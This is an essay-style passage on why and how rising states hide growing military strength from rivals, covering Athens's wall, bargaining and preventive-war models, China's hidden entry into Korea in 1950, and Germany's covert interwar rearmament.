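# Hiding rising strength to avoid provoking rivals

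## What hiding strength means and what it is meant to prevent

A state that is gaining power sometimes conceals the gain, or plays it down, so that other states do not arm, form alliances or attack before the gain is complete. Rivals can often stop a state while it is still building up, but they may not be able to once it has finished. Germany hid forbidden weapons from the victors of the First World War, and Deng Xiaoping advised China's officials to keep a low profile after 1989. The issue now arises in artificial intelligence, where a company or government might build a lead that outsiders cannot see.

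One of the oldest accounts of the strategy concerns the rebuilding of Athens in 479 BC and comes from Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, written later that century. After the Persian invaders withdrew from Greece, the Athenians returned to a ruined city and at once prepared to rebuild. Sparta, the leading land power, sent envoys to ask them to leave the city without a wall. Sparta's allies had pushed for the embassy because the new Athenian navy alarmed them, but the envoys did not mention this. They argued that the Persians could use a walled city outside the Peloponnese as a base if they returned.

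The Athenian statesman Themistocles persuaded his fellow citizens to dismiss the envoys with a promise to send an embassy of their own. He then left for Sparta, telling his colleagues to stay behind until the wall was high enough to defend. The whole population worked on it, including women and children, and pulled down houses and public buildings for material. In Sparta, Themistocles avoided the authorities, and when officials asked why, he said he was waiting for his colleagues and wondered what was keeping them. The Spartans liked him and believed him until one traveller after another reported that the wall was going up. Themistocles told them not to trust rumours and to send reputable people to look for themselves. They did, and he secretly sent word to Athens to hold the inspectors there, without open force, until he was safely home. Once his colleagues had arrived with news that the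 wall was high enough, he told the Spartans plainly that Athens had a wall that could protect its people.

The story has four parts that any attempt of this kind needs: something to hide, a rival who would object to it, a delay, and a moment of disclosure. Sparta knew from the start that Athens meant to build a wall, so Themistocles only had to hide how fast it was rising. He chose to disclose it on the day it became defensible, well before it was finished.

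It is hard to say how near Athens came to failing, because nobody knows whether the Spartans would have marched. Thucydides reports that they showed no anger, felt friendly towards Athens after the war, and had apparently meant to advise and not to obstruct. He also notes that in his own day the wall's foundations still held unworked stones and columns from tombs, laid in whatever order people had carried them up. This supports his account of the haste, but not of the conversations in Sparta. It is more certain that Themistocles then had the Athenians fortify Piraeus, the harbour of the fleet on which they later built an empire.

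### What a rising state has to fear

Counterbalancing, or balancing, is action by other states to offset a rising power. They can arm themselves (internal balancing) or ally against it (external balancing). A preventive attack is force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. For Sparta, that would have meant marching on Athens while the wall was half built.

Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided balancing by alliance but consistently armed and imitated their rivals' military advances. A rising state cannot stop its rivals from arming by sowing discord among them, because a government needs no partner's consent to arm. Hiding the build-up can still slow their response, because rivals that learn of it late need years to raise armies and fleets, and they can imitate only the advances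 they know about.

States also do not automatically balance against a rising power. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon reviewed four books and judged that together they gave strong grounds against treating an even balance of power as the normal condition of international politics. So if a state hid its strength and met no opposition, the hiding may not be the reason, since other states may not have opposed it anyway.

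What, then, provokes states to balance when they do? Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the balance of power, held that states which are free to choose join the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Stephen Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, disagreed. States balance, he argued, against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful one. Threat in his account depends on four things:

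- total power, meaning the resources a state can draw on
- geographic proximity
- offensive capability, meaning the means to attack others and not merely to hold its own ground
- perceived intentions.

If two states are equally strong and one of them seems more aggressive, others will line up against that one.

Walt tested the argument on the alliance choices of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, but his most striking numbers concern the great powers. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria. After Russia left the war and the United States entered, the share held by Germany's opponents reached 51.7 percent. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, but Western Europe allied with the United States. These coalitions make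 sense if governments feared the side that seemed more likely to attack, but not if they simply joined the weaker side.

A weakness of the theory is that perceived intentions are hard to measure, and a historian who already knows that a state balanced can nearly always find that it felt threatened. Walt concedes that a "balance of threats" would be difficult to measure, but adds that the balance of power is too. For a government that wants to rise unopposed, however, the role of perception is an opportunity, because opposition depends on how its rivals judge it, and it can influence their judgement.

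A rising state's government cannot move its country further from its rivals, but it can disguise the other three components of threat. It can hide capability by understating its forces or disguising what its factories make. It can also build openly and hide its ambition, letting others suppose that a new fleet is meant to guard trade. If it does both, a rival that sees through the false figures may still accept the harmless explanation. Hiding ambition alone can delay a rival's response considerably. Walt attributes the slow response to Nazi Germany to confusion about Hitler's ultimate aims, which later events cleared up.

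A state can hide some of its strength because assessments of national power are always approximations, as the Washington think tank Defense Priorities (2024) points out. One standard measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, combines military expenditure, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A government can falsify its military budget and disguise soldiers as policemen, but it will have much more trouble hiding its steel output or its cities. So a state that is growing richer can seldom hide its potential, and usually hides instead how much of that potential it is turning into arms.

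### What concealment is not

Strictly, concealment means keeping others from learning how strong one is or is becoming. Feigned weakness is an active form of it, in which a state acts weaker than it is so that its rival underestimates it. Neither is the usual way governments handle information about their strength. Montgomery (2019), in *Signals of strength*, observes that scholars have typically assumed that states either disguise or downplay their capabilities, or advertise them for prestige or to communicate resolve. He argues that states often stage demonstrations because military strength is hard to gauge from outside, and a state that wants to deter an enemy or reassure an ally may have to prove that its weapons are credible.

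Reassurance is the attempt to persuade others that one's intentions are harmless, whatever one's strength. It addresses intentions, Walt's fourth component, and does not hide the others. Themistocles turned to it as soon as he stopped concealing Athens's wall. After telling the Spartans about the wall, he argued that it was good for the whole Greek alliance, since members without equal military strength could not give equal or fair counsel. Reassurance may be sincere or false, and a state can offer it while concealing nothing. People confuse it with concealment because states often use both together. The two fail differently, because an inspector can expose a hidden wall by measuring it but cannot measure an intention.

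Armies also keep secrets to protect a weapon's effectiveness in battle. In the 1860s the French developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, in strict secrecy. They wanted to surprise their enemy with the weapon, not to make France look weak. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020), a study for a Washington defence institute, notes that the secrecy gave the army so little chance to work out how to use the gun that it made almost no difference in the war of 1870. Such secrecy suits capabilities that an enemy can neutralise quickly once it knows of them. Mahnken (2021), in a magazine article drawn from the study, gives code-breaking and electronic warfare as the classic examples. A country may keep such capabilities secret for decades while openly displaying the rest of its military strength.

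*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019/20) describes the choice between revealing a secret weapon and concealing it as a trade-off between political advantage in peacetime and effectiveness in war. A weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. Mahnken quotes George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, as saying "There's no deterrence in a black program", meaning a program whose existence is secret.

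Deliberate ambiguity is one way to avoid that difficulty. For decades Israel has neither confirmed nor denied that it has nuclear weapons. Its neighbours assume that it has them and behave with the caution Israel wants, while its allies do not have to respond to an open declaration. Ambiguity is meant to keep rivals unsure and worried, whereas a state concealing its rise wants them to reach a low estimate of its strength and be comfortable with it.

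A state that bluffs claims more strength than it has, which is the opposite of concealment. Nikita Khrushchev did this with Soviet ballistic missiles, until President Kennedy let him know that the United States knew it was ahead. Both strategies rely on the same tools, including control of the press and staged displays for foreign visitors, and a government can move from one to the other as its position changes. Concealment tempts rivals to do too little, whereas bluff may scare them into arming against forces that do not exist.

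### How to tell whether concealment succeeded

The vulnerable period lasts from the start of a build-up until rivals can no longer stop or offset it. For Athens, it ended when the wall reached a defensible height. The response chain is the four steps a rival must complete within that period. The rival must notice the build-up, believe what it has noticed, decide what to do, and act. Acting means having measures in effect, so ordering new warships is not enough until they are in service.

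Concealment succeeds if the vulnerable period is shorter than the time the rival takes over all four steps:

vulnerable period < time to notice + time to believe + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a state needs five years to complete its build-up. Its rival needs three years from the start of the build-up to notice it and believe it is happening, and one more year to decide and act. The rival then completes its response a year before the build-up is finished, so the concealment fails. To succeed, the rising state would have to delay its rival by more than a year, finish more than a year sooner, or gain more than a year by combining the two.

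Whether the secrecy is good enough depends on how the rival responds. If the rival still takes three years to notice the rising state's build-up and believe it is real, then six months to decide and six months to prepare an air strike, it can strike after four years, a year before the build-up is complete. If it can only respond by building up its own forces, and this takes three years, it finishes after six and a half years, which is a year and a half too late. Hiding can also slow the rising state's build-up. If secrecy adds eighteen months to the time the rival needs to notice, but scattered workshops and untrained crews add six months to the build-up, then the strike and the build-up both take five and a half years, so the rising state has gained a year on its rival but is still not safe.

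Concealment mostly acts on the early steps of a rival's response. As Mahnken puts it, one aim can be to make competitors believe that a capability does not exist or is only a theoretical possibility for the future, so that they see no need to spend money on countering it now. Themistocles had to act on later steps, because Sparta had noticed before Athens began building its wall. To keep the Spartans from believing the wall was going up, he relied on his good name and then asked them to send inspectors, which seemed open and gained him more time. He delayed their decision by staying away from the assembly, so they had no embassy to answer. By the time he spoke openly, Athens had a defensible wall and was holding the Spartan inspectors, which made it harder for Sparta to act.

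The inequality shows whether the rival was late, but not why. A government may see a build-up clearly, believe the reports, and then spend years arguing about the cost of a reply. Mahnken lists what shapes a competitor's response to a newly revealed capability: internal debate over its meaning and the motive behind it, technical limits, lack of time, and the resources and options available. A rising state can benefit from all of these without hiding anything. So a historian has to establish when the first reports came in, when ministers accepted them, when a cabinet chose a policy, and when the policy took effect. If the reports were early and accurate and the ministers believed them, the rising state owed its success to its rival's hesitation, even if it had tried hard to hide its strength.

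## When hiding pays and when it backfires

Bargaining theory gives a strong state a reason to prove its strength, so a state that hides it needs explaining. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that because war is wasteful, two governments should nearly always have some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In his example, two states must divide $100. Either can choose war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and both do better with any split that gives each side more than $30. But if each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

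The two could clear up the disagreement by telling each other about their forces, but Fearon argues that they fail to because each has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. A weak state can claim to be strong as easily as a strong one can, so rivals discount the claim. To get better terms, a strong state has to do something that a weak one would not risk, such as making a public threat that would humiliate its leaders if they abandoned it. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) sums up the lesson that scholars drew from such models: "Pretending to be weak does not pay."

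Fearon's other explanation for war is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a bargain. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival fair terms today, but nothing forces it to keep them once it has the upper hand. A rival that foresees this may prefer to fight now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to the period before one state builds superintelligent AI. A rising state that proves its strength may therefore provoke the attack it fears, but if it hides its strength, it gives up the better terms it could have had. Whether hiding is the better choice depends on how well the rival can detect the state's strength and how it would respond.

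### Arming in secret while the rival can still strike

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power between states come from decisions to invest in arms. Theories of preventive war often start instead from economic growth, which shifts power even if no one decides that it should. A threat can deter a decision to arm. If a rival could see every such investment, it could threaten to attack as soon as one began, and the state would not begin. War becomes possible when a state can arm in secret and reveal its new strength only after acquiring it.

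Their basic model has two periods and runs in four steps:

1. The state decides whether to arm, at a cost k. The new weapons will be ready only in the second period.
2. If the state is arming, the rival receives unambiguous evidence of it with probability p. If the state is not arming, no such evidence appears.
3. The rival attacks or offers a peaceful division of whatever the two are disputing.
4. If the rival has not attacked, a state that armed is now stronger and can claim a larger share.

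G, the gain from arming, is the extra share the state could claim later, discounted for the delay. C is the value that a preventive war would destroy. G, C and k are fractions of what the two states divide in one period.

If G is smaller than k, arming is not worth its price and the state leaves it alone. If G is larger than k but smaller than C, the state arms and the rival puts up with it, because stopping it would cost more than living with it. Secrecy adds nothing in either case. It matters when G is larger than both k and C, so that the state would like to arm and the rival would fight to prevent it. Arming then pays only if the rival sees nothing, which happens with probability 1 − p. The state stays unarmed, and the rival stays at peace, if

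(1 − p) × G ≤ k

Suppose G is 0.4 and k is 0.05. Arming is then worth its cost only if it goes unnoticed more than 12.5 percent of the time (0.05/0.4), so the rival can keep the peace by detecting at least 87.5 percent of attempts.

Below that level, neither side can settle on one course. If the state always armed, the rival would always attack and the arming would be wasted. If the state never armed, the rival would relax and arming would pay. In equilibrium both are unpredictable: the state arms some of the time, and the rival sometimes attacks although it has seen nothing. With C set at 0.2, the formulas in the appendix by Debs and Monteiro give these figures:

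| Chance of detecting arming | State arms | Rival keeps the peace after seeing nothing | War breaks out | Share of wars fought against a state that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 16% | 86% | 44% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% | 83% | 30% |
| 80% | 83% | 63% | 79% | 8% |
| 87.5% or more | never | always | never | none |

War is so frequent here because the example assumes that arming takes little from the state and gains it a lot, so the pattern is more instructive than the levels. In the row for 50 percent, the state arms in 60 of every 90 confrontations, and the rival finds proof in 30 of those and attacks. In the other 60 confrontations the rival finds nothing, although the state is arming in half of them. Attacking sets the rival back 0.2 and prevents a loss of 0.4 if the state is arming, so at even odds an attack is just worth making. The rival attacks in three quarters of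 those 60 cases, and half of the states it hits were not arming. Poor detection is therefore dangerous to states with nothing to hide, because the rival can't tell them apart from states that are hiding successfully.

The second column shows that, surprisingly, the state arms more often as detection improves, until the chance of detection reaches 87.5 percent and it stops arming altogether. A rival with good intelligence is more likely to trust a report that nothing is happening, so it holds back more often, and the state exploits this. The sudden drop to zero is less believable, because it requires both governments to know the exact chance of detection, and no intelligence service knows how much it is missing.

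The formulas also imply that the ability to arm in secret brings the state no benefit on average, because what it gains when it escapes notice only offsets the cost of arming. The rival is worse off than under full transparency by 0.2, the whole cost of a war. Reliable inspections could therefore make both governments better off, provided the rival shares some of what it saves. Otherwise the state has no reason to admit the inspectors.

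Mistaken preventive attacks are more common when attacking brings smaller losses, because the rival needs less suspicion to justify it. If C falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and detection stays at 50 percent, the state arms in 40 percent of cases instead of 67, but the share of wars fought against an unarmed state rises from 30 to 56 percent. The same should hold for any substitute for invasion that brings smaller losses, including sabotage of a weapons plant or an AI project. In a longer version of the game, an attack disarms the state for a fixed number of periods. The formulas show that the more periods this lasts, the larger the share of attacks that fall on states that were not arming.

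A rival might instead persuade the state to remain unarmed by offering it a larger share in every period. Debs and Monteiro find that this can fail even if both governments are very patient. The more the rival has to concede, the more it would gain by attacking, since war disarms the state without these concessions.

Debs and Monteiro also applied their argument to the causes of the Iraq War. The United States invaded in March 2003 to remove weapons programmes that it believed Iraq was hiding, but its inspectors later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. In the model, the United States is a rival that attacks because it lacks conclusive evidence and fears what it may be missing. Iraq had secretly pursued nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, so the American government had reason to think that a lack of evidence proved little.

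The case fits the model but cannot confirm it, because American leaders would have ordered the same invasion if they had misread the intelligence or wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein for other reasons. The model also understates what Iraq stood to lose. It assumes that the rival's peaceful offers are so small that the state does no worse in a war, whereas Saddam lost his government and then his life. If an attack left the state worse off by a further 0.4, and the other numbers in the first example stayed the same, detecting about 44 percent of attempts would be enough to deter arming. By that reckoning, Iraq had good reason not to arm. Its problem was convincing Washington of that, and the model includes no way for an innocent state to do so.

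### Feigning weakness: China in Korea, 1950

Debs and Monteiro explain why a state might hide a build-up from a rival that could still stop it. Slantchev asks why a state that already has the forces it needs would hide them in a crisis, when showing them might get it what it wants without a war. His example is China's entry into the Korean War.

In late September 1950, North Korea's army was collapsing before the American-led forces of the United Nations. Rather than stop at the 38th parallel, the line that had divided North from South, the American government decided to go on and unify the country. It had concluded that China was very unlikely to intervene. China had not sent significant forces south of the Yalu River, its border with Korea. It had not prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy, and it had not intervened right after the American landing at Inchon, which looked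 like the best military moment to do so. It had issued propaganda and sent warnings through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. At one point it softened its demand, saying that South Korean troops could cross the parallel if the Americans stayed behind it.

In late November the American command in the Far East estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, facing over 440,000 UN troops with far more firepower. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to bring the troops home by Christmas. A Chinese counter-attack shattered it. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, marching them along mountain roads and hiding men, animals and equipment by day. If a unit had to move in daylight, every man had to stand still when aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved.

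The strategist Thomas Schelling found it hard to explain why China entered the Korean War in secret. If China wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, he wrote, an early and conspicuous entry might have persuaded them to settle for what they had already won. China instead launched a surprise attack, which had no prospect of deterring anyone.

In Slantchev's model, a state wants its rival to think it strong while they are bargaining, but weak if they end up fighting. Only the state knows whether it is strong or weak. It demands a share of some prize, and the rival either accepts or goes to war. Before fighting, the rival can mobilise extra forces at a cost. Slantchev assumes that mobilising is worth the cost against a strong opponent but not against a weak one.

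Some invented numbers show how it works. Against an unmobilised rival, a strong state wins with probability 0.80 and a weak one with probability 0.30. Against a mobilised rival, the figures fall to 0.50 and 0.25. Mobilising therefore improves the rival's chances by 0.30 if the state is strong and by 0.05 if it is weak. Let the cost of mobilising be 0.10 of the prize, and let q be the probability that the rival gives to the state's being strong. The rival mobilises if the improvement it expects is larger than the cost:

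0.30 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q) > 0.10

This holds when q is greater than 0.2. In general, the rival mobilises when

q > (cost of mobilising − gain against a weak state) ÷ (gain against a strong state − gain against a weak state)

The rival thus does not need to think the state is probably strong. In this example, a suspicion of one in five is enough.

Now suppose war also lowers each side's payoff by 0.10. In what Slantchev calls a feint equilibrium, a strong state can demand 0.70 of the prize, which reveals its strength, but the rival refuses two times in three and fights fully mobilised. That risk keeps weak states from bluffing with the same demand. A strong state can also make the same modest demand as a weak one, 0.50, which the rival will accept. Both demands give a strong state 0.50 on average, so it sometimes makes one and sometimes the other. Out of 40 strong and 40 weak states, ten strong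 ones will join all the weak ones in making the modest demand, which leaves the rival's suspicion at exactly one in five. If strong states pretended more often, a modest demand would alarm the rival.

The strong state that hides its strength by asking for 0.50 gives up any chance of 0.70, because nobody makes concessions to strength they do not know about. In return, it avoids a war against a prepared enemy.

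If war does little damage, a strong state may hide its strength to draw its rival into war unprepared. When the damage is only 0.02 for each side, a modest demand would bring the strong state 0.42 if accepted, compared with 0.48 from fighting a mobilised rival and 0.78 from fighting an unmobilised one. The strong state therefore makes a modest demand only because the rival may refuse it and fight without having mobilised.

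Such feints would be more common if mobilising had a higher cost, because the rival would need stronger suspicions to justify it. If the cost rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the level of suspicion at which the rival mobilises rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and strong states feign weakness two thirds of the time instead of a quarter. Strong states feign weakness less often when surprise would help them more. If a strong state would beat an unmobilised rival 95 percent of the time instead of 80, the rival has so much to lose by being unready that it mobilises on a suspicion of one in eight, and the share of strong states that feign weakness falls to about 14 percent. A state hiding a decisive advantage should therefore expect its rivals to take precautions on thin evidence, if they know such an advantage is possible.

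The same threshold applies to the choice Green and Long describe between revealing a secret weapon and concealing it. If a rival that learned of the weapon could do little to counter it, or would not pay to do so, the state loses almost nothing by revealing it and may win concessions.

China was in the opposite position in 1950. UN air power could have destroyed its columns on the roads before they met the enemy, so China tried hard to get Soviet air cover. MacArthur assured President Truman that if the Chinese intervened "there would be the greatest slaughter". An open mobilisation might have deterred the Americans, but if deterrence had failed, it would have exposed the army to bombing and given Washington time to send more forces.

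It is uncertain how far this explains what Mao's government did. Slantchev calls his account of the episode stylised, and concedes that once Mao had decided to intervene, no Chinese threat may have been able to stop the Americans without open Soviet support. If so, China gave up nothing by hiding its army. The historian Chen Jian has argued that China's leaders wanted the fight, which would be enough to explain why they chose surprise. Richard Ned Lebow thought the Chinese threat was credible and blamed the Americans for dismissing it. Slantchev rejects both views, but his model can't be used to establish which account is right, because all three are consistent with China hiding its army and its warning failing.

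The episode is firmer evidence about the response chain. American reconnaissance missed most of the Chinese troops, and American officials did not believe China's threats, largely because they saw no troops behind them. China's secrecy thus disrupted two steps in the chain. But it had to last only weeks, against an advancing enemy with little time to look, while a state hiding an economic or technical rise has to keep it hidden for years.

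A government that hides its strength from a rival can also misjudge the rival's strength. If the rival is confident because it has been fooled, its confidence is not evidence of real strength. The government will therefore dismiss threats and risky moves that it would otherwise have taken as warnings, because it believes the rival does not know what it is facing. Slantchev thinks this makes some crises very hard to settle, because neither side can learn from the other's behaviour and only fighting will correct their mistakes.

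He also concludes that open debate can hurt elected leaders in a crisis. Many scholars think it helps them by making their threats believable, but a believable threat also gives the rival reason to prepare. A leader who cannot hide his resolve has to run higher risks to get good terms when he is resolved, and gets worse terms when he is not. In the example above, a weak state gets 0.50 because strong states sometimes copy it. If everyone knew it was weak, it could demand only 0.40.

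The argument extends to secret defensive alliances. A secret ally deters nobody, but announcing the alliance might prompt the enemy to arm or find allies of its own, which could cancel the deterrent benefit. Shuhei Kurizaki, whose work Slantchev discusses, found a different motive for secrecy in a crisis. A government can give way to a private threat without public humiliation, so it may concede even when it suspects a bluff. The state making the threat keeps it private to make it easier for the rival to concede, and gains nothing by seeming weak.

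Hiding its strength may have backfired for Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, and Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish's suggestion that this may have come from a deliberate Japanese policy of secrecy. Britain, Japan's ally, had a better idea of its capabilities. If Nish is right, the secrecy made Russia easier to surprise but also gave it less reason to compromise. However, the Russians could have felt this contempt even without Japanese secrecy.

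### When reassurance works better

A state that fears a preventive attack can also try to persuade its rival that it means no harm, but a state with something to hide would make the same friendly gestures. Iran has consistently called its nuclear programme peaceful. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, points out that Iran would say this even if it wanted the programme to shift the balance of power with the United States.

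*Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its interests really conflict with those of a rising state. If the declining state dropped its guard at every sign of cooperation, a hostile rising state would have good reason to fake cooperation until it was strong enough to stop. If the declining state keeps up limited containment short of war, a hostile state gains less by faking cooperation and does it less often, so continued cooperation is better evidence of the rising state's intentions. In the model, this is enough to avoid preventive war even when the shift in power is large.

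Limited containment is itself a mild form of counterbalancing, so a rising state that takes this route accepts some opposition to avoid worse. A state that relies on concealment is trying to avoid even that, and if it is exposed, it may lose both its secrecy and its rival's trust. The rival learns how strong it has become and has reason to doubt everything it said about its intentions. Debs and Monteiro's model covers only the immediate consequence, that the rival attacks as soon as it has proof. In practice the loss of trust may last much longer, as it did for Iraq after 1991.

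The choice also depends on whether the rival is willing to take preventive action. *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, a doctoral dissertation at Emory University, argues that West Germany set out to reassure France between 1949 and 1955 because it feared such action. This reassurance, it argues, encouraged France to accept limited German rearmament. Between 1933 and 1938, by its account, Germany had instead exploited France's unwillingness to take preventive action.

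### What the models leave out

Both main models have only two players, so no third state can ally with the rival or abandon the rising state. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival can attack or make an offer, but it cannot build up its own forces. In Slantchev's, the rival can mobilise, but only after refusing a demand, and its forces are ready at once. Neither model lets the rival arm over several years, which is the most common way great powers respond to a rising one.

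Evidence is also much clearer in the models than in real life. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival gets either conclusive evidence of arming or none at all, and never sees signs of arming that isn't happening. Real intelligence is fragmentary, and officials disagree about what it means. The American estimate of 70,000, for example, was inconclusive and wrong, but it supported what commanders already believed.

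In these models, the rival cannot see whether the state is arming, but it knows that the state could be, how much the state would gain and how likely it is to be caught, so seeing no sign of arming never fully reassures the rival. But a government that has not thought of the possibility will take no precautions. Concealment might therefore succeed more often than the models predict when the thing hidden is new, and less often when rivals have been fooled before.

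The largest omission in Debs and Monteiro's model is the rival that knows about the arming and still does not act. In the model, a rival with proof attacks immediately if it expects to gain more than it loses. Otherwise it tolerates the arming, and the state has no need to hide. The model assumes that believing, deciding and acting take no time. A real cabinet may hesitate for years after getting proof, or expect war to be so damaging that the rising state could have armed openly and been safe.

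One way to tell such reluctance from successful concealment is to look for a moment when the state revealed its strength, or its rivals discovered it, while they could still have stopped its rise. If they did nothing, their reluctance was probably already protecting the state, and the secrecy may have added little.

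## Germany between the wars: weapons first hidden, then exaggerated

Germany's rivals learned of its secret rearmament several times while they could still have stopped it, so the interwar years are a good test of how much the secrecy achieved. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles cut the German army from more than five million men to 100,000 and banned conscription, military aircraft, tanks, submarines and poison gas. An Inter-Allied Control Commission, mostly British and French officers, was to supervise the destruction of weapons and the conversion of arms factories to civilian work.

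In *Covert German Rearmament* (1984), Barton Whaley, a scholar of deception, divided the interwar years into three periods: evasion of the treaty until 1926, rearmament from 1927 to 1935, and rearmament combined with bluff until the war. Gordon, an American intelligence analyst, uses this scheme in *Long-Term Deception* (2018) to trace the German air force through all three periods. Gordon argues that because the deception outlived several changes of government and policy, a British analyst in 1938 needed to look back as far as 1919.

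### Deceiving the inspectors

The treaty named only one aircraft, the Fokker D.VII, a fighter the Allies had learned to fear. Its Dutch manufacturer, Anthony Fokker, hid D.VIIs in barns, then sent 120 of them and 400 engines to the Netherlands by train, under coverings that disguised their shape. He left a few behind for the inspectors to find, so they would not suspect he had moved the rest. Fokker probably wanted mainly to save his business, but the German government later benefited from the planes and designs that got out of the country.

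The inspectors made more than 800 visits in six weeks of September and October 1924. But the Allies had let the German defence ministry set up a liaison office, the Army Peace Commission, and factories often knew in advance that an inspection was coming. This concession astonished German officials, who had expected the inspectors to go where they liked without notice. The inspectors also lost time chasing rumours, including one that factories were making prams that soldiers could turn into machine guns.

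The army got round the limit on its size by keeping men who could lead a larger force. *World War I Versailles Peace Treaty*, a history page that relies on the pacifist Emil Gumbel, counts 4,000 officers, 20,000 non-commissioned officers, 38,000 men of the rank just above private and only 38,000 ordinary soldiers. The army also trained illegal reserves in border patrols, home guards and youth groups, whose names and headquarters changed constantly. Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, a paper that draws on his book *Faustian Bargain* (2021), reports that by 1932 the army had plans to expand rapidly to 21 divisions, although the treaty allowed only ten.

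German firms carried on forbidden design work in other countries. A German-owned Dutch company designed submarines, shipyards in Finland and Spain built them, and German sailors out of uniform ran the sea trials. A Swedish subsidiary of the aircraft maker Junkers built a two-seat fighter.

Most of the money for the secret programmes came from the state budget. Each year the chancellor's office and the defence ministry asked the Reichstag for more than they needed for items such as parts and labour, and spent the difference on these programmes. After the inspectors left, the aviation office received ten million marks from a hidden "blue" budget to build airfields in parts of the country that foreign military attachés seldom visited. A special branch of the audit office administered the money.

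Germany could make some of its preparations openly. The Allies accepted that it should have civil aviation, so it founded a commercial flying school and a state airline, Lufthansa. It used both to train and employ military pilots. In 1926 the Paris Air Agreement allowed German firms to build high-performance aircraft for air shows and speed records, which gave them a basis for later warplanes.

### The bases in the Soviet Union

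The inspectors had no authority in Soviet Russia. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, wanted to make and test weapons there that the treaty banned. Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army, wanted German capital and expertise. Both men also wanted to destroy Poland, which had gained land from both countries. Germany and Soviet Russia restored diplomatic relations in April 1922 with the Treaty of Rapallo, and their armies negotiated further agreements in secret.

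Seeckt first tried to move arms production to the Soviet Union. Junkers opened a large aircraft works at Fili, outside Moscow, and other firms took over Soviet arms factories, but most of these ventures failed in the ruined Soviet economy. The German and Soviet armies had more success with three sites for training and testing. The figures below come from Johnson and from Junge's *Lipetsk, the hidden German flying school*, a detailed account on a website about Fokker's aircraft.

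| Site | Purpose | In use | People and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipetsk | Flying school and aircraft testing | 1925–1933 | Trained 120 German fighter pilots, 100 observers and 220 ground crew; began with 50 Fokker D.XIII fighters |
| Kama, near Kazan | Tank school and tank testing | 1929–1933 | Trained more than 200 students, German and Soviet, including about 30 German tank specialists |
| Tomka, near the Volga | Poison gas trials | From 1928 to the early 1930s, after trials near Moscow in 1926 | German and Soviet scientists tested ways of spraying gas from aircraft |

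The first fighters at Lipetsk were left over from the Ruhr crisis of 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's main industrial region because Germany had fallen behind with reparations. Agents of the German army ordered the planes from Fokker with money from industrialists and told him that a firm in Argentina wanted them. By the time he had built them, the crisis had passed and the army had nowhere to keep them. In May 1925 a freighter took the 50 Fokker D.XIII fighters in crates from Stettin to Leningrad, and Soviet trains carried them on to Lipetsk.

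The army formally discharged officers before they went to the fighter pilot school at Lipetsk and reinstated them afterwards. There they wore civilian clothes or Soviet uniforms without badges of rank. Lipetsk had its own customs office, which kept shipments away from border posts that foreign agents might be watching. The school aimed to train only about ten fighter pilots a year. By 1929 it cost nearly four million marks a year, and in 1931, its busiest year, it had 300 German staff and trainees.

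Most of Germany's aircraft makers tested prototypes at Lipetsk, while engineers from Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall took their tank designs to Kama. In *Sowing the Wind*, an earlier article in War on the Rocks, Johnson traces the Panzer I to Panzer IV, which made up most of Germany's wartime tank production, to the work at Kama. The gas trials convinced the army's leaders that gas would not suit the fast, mobile warfare they were planning.

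### What the Allies knew by 1927

Reports of military cooperation between Germany and Soviet Russia appeared almost at once. In May 1922 *The Times* of London printed a supposed secret military annex to the Treaty of Rapallo, under which Germany would supply arms for 180 Soviet divisions. Both governments denied it. Hale (1989), in *German-Soviet Military Relations in the Era of Rapallo*, notes that few people took the story seriously at the time and that later historians have found no such annex. The report was apparently false, but the two armies were working together.

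Much better evidence came out in 1926. In October dock workers at Stettin became suspicious of three Soviet ships, insisted on seeing the cargo and found about 350,000 grenades for the German army. Junkers, which had lost a lot of money at Fili, then gave members of the Reichstag a memorandum on its activities in Russia. On 3 December the *Manchester Guardian* reported on arms shipments from Russia and a secret plan between German and Soviet officers. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a leading Social Democrat, described the cooperation in the Reichstag. The German government, which had known little of what its army was doing, lost a vote of confidence and fell.

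The Allies withdrew their inspectors on 31 January 1927, at Britain's request. The commission wrote in its final report that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". Gordon thinks the report had no effect in London and Paris because it contained no conclusive proof of German deceit. That is hard to accept, because only weeks earlier newspapers had described illegal shipments in detail and a German government had fallen because of them. If ministers had wanted firmer proof, they could have kept the inspectors in Germany to look for it.

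Johnson gives political reasons in his War on the Rocks article. British leaders were sympathetic to Germany, and British firms wanted its business. France was more willing to act but too weak to do so alone, and the United States was indifferent. Johnson writes elsewhere that by 1927 the British saw Germany as a possible partner, while the French saw it as a future enemy.

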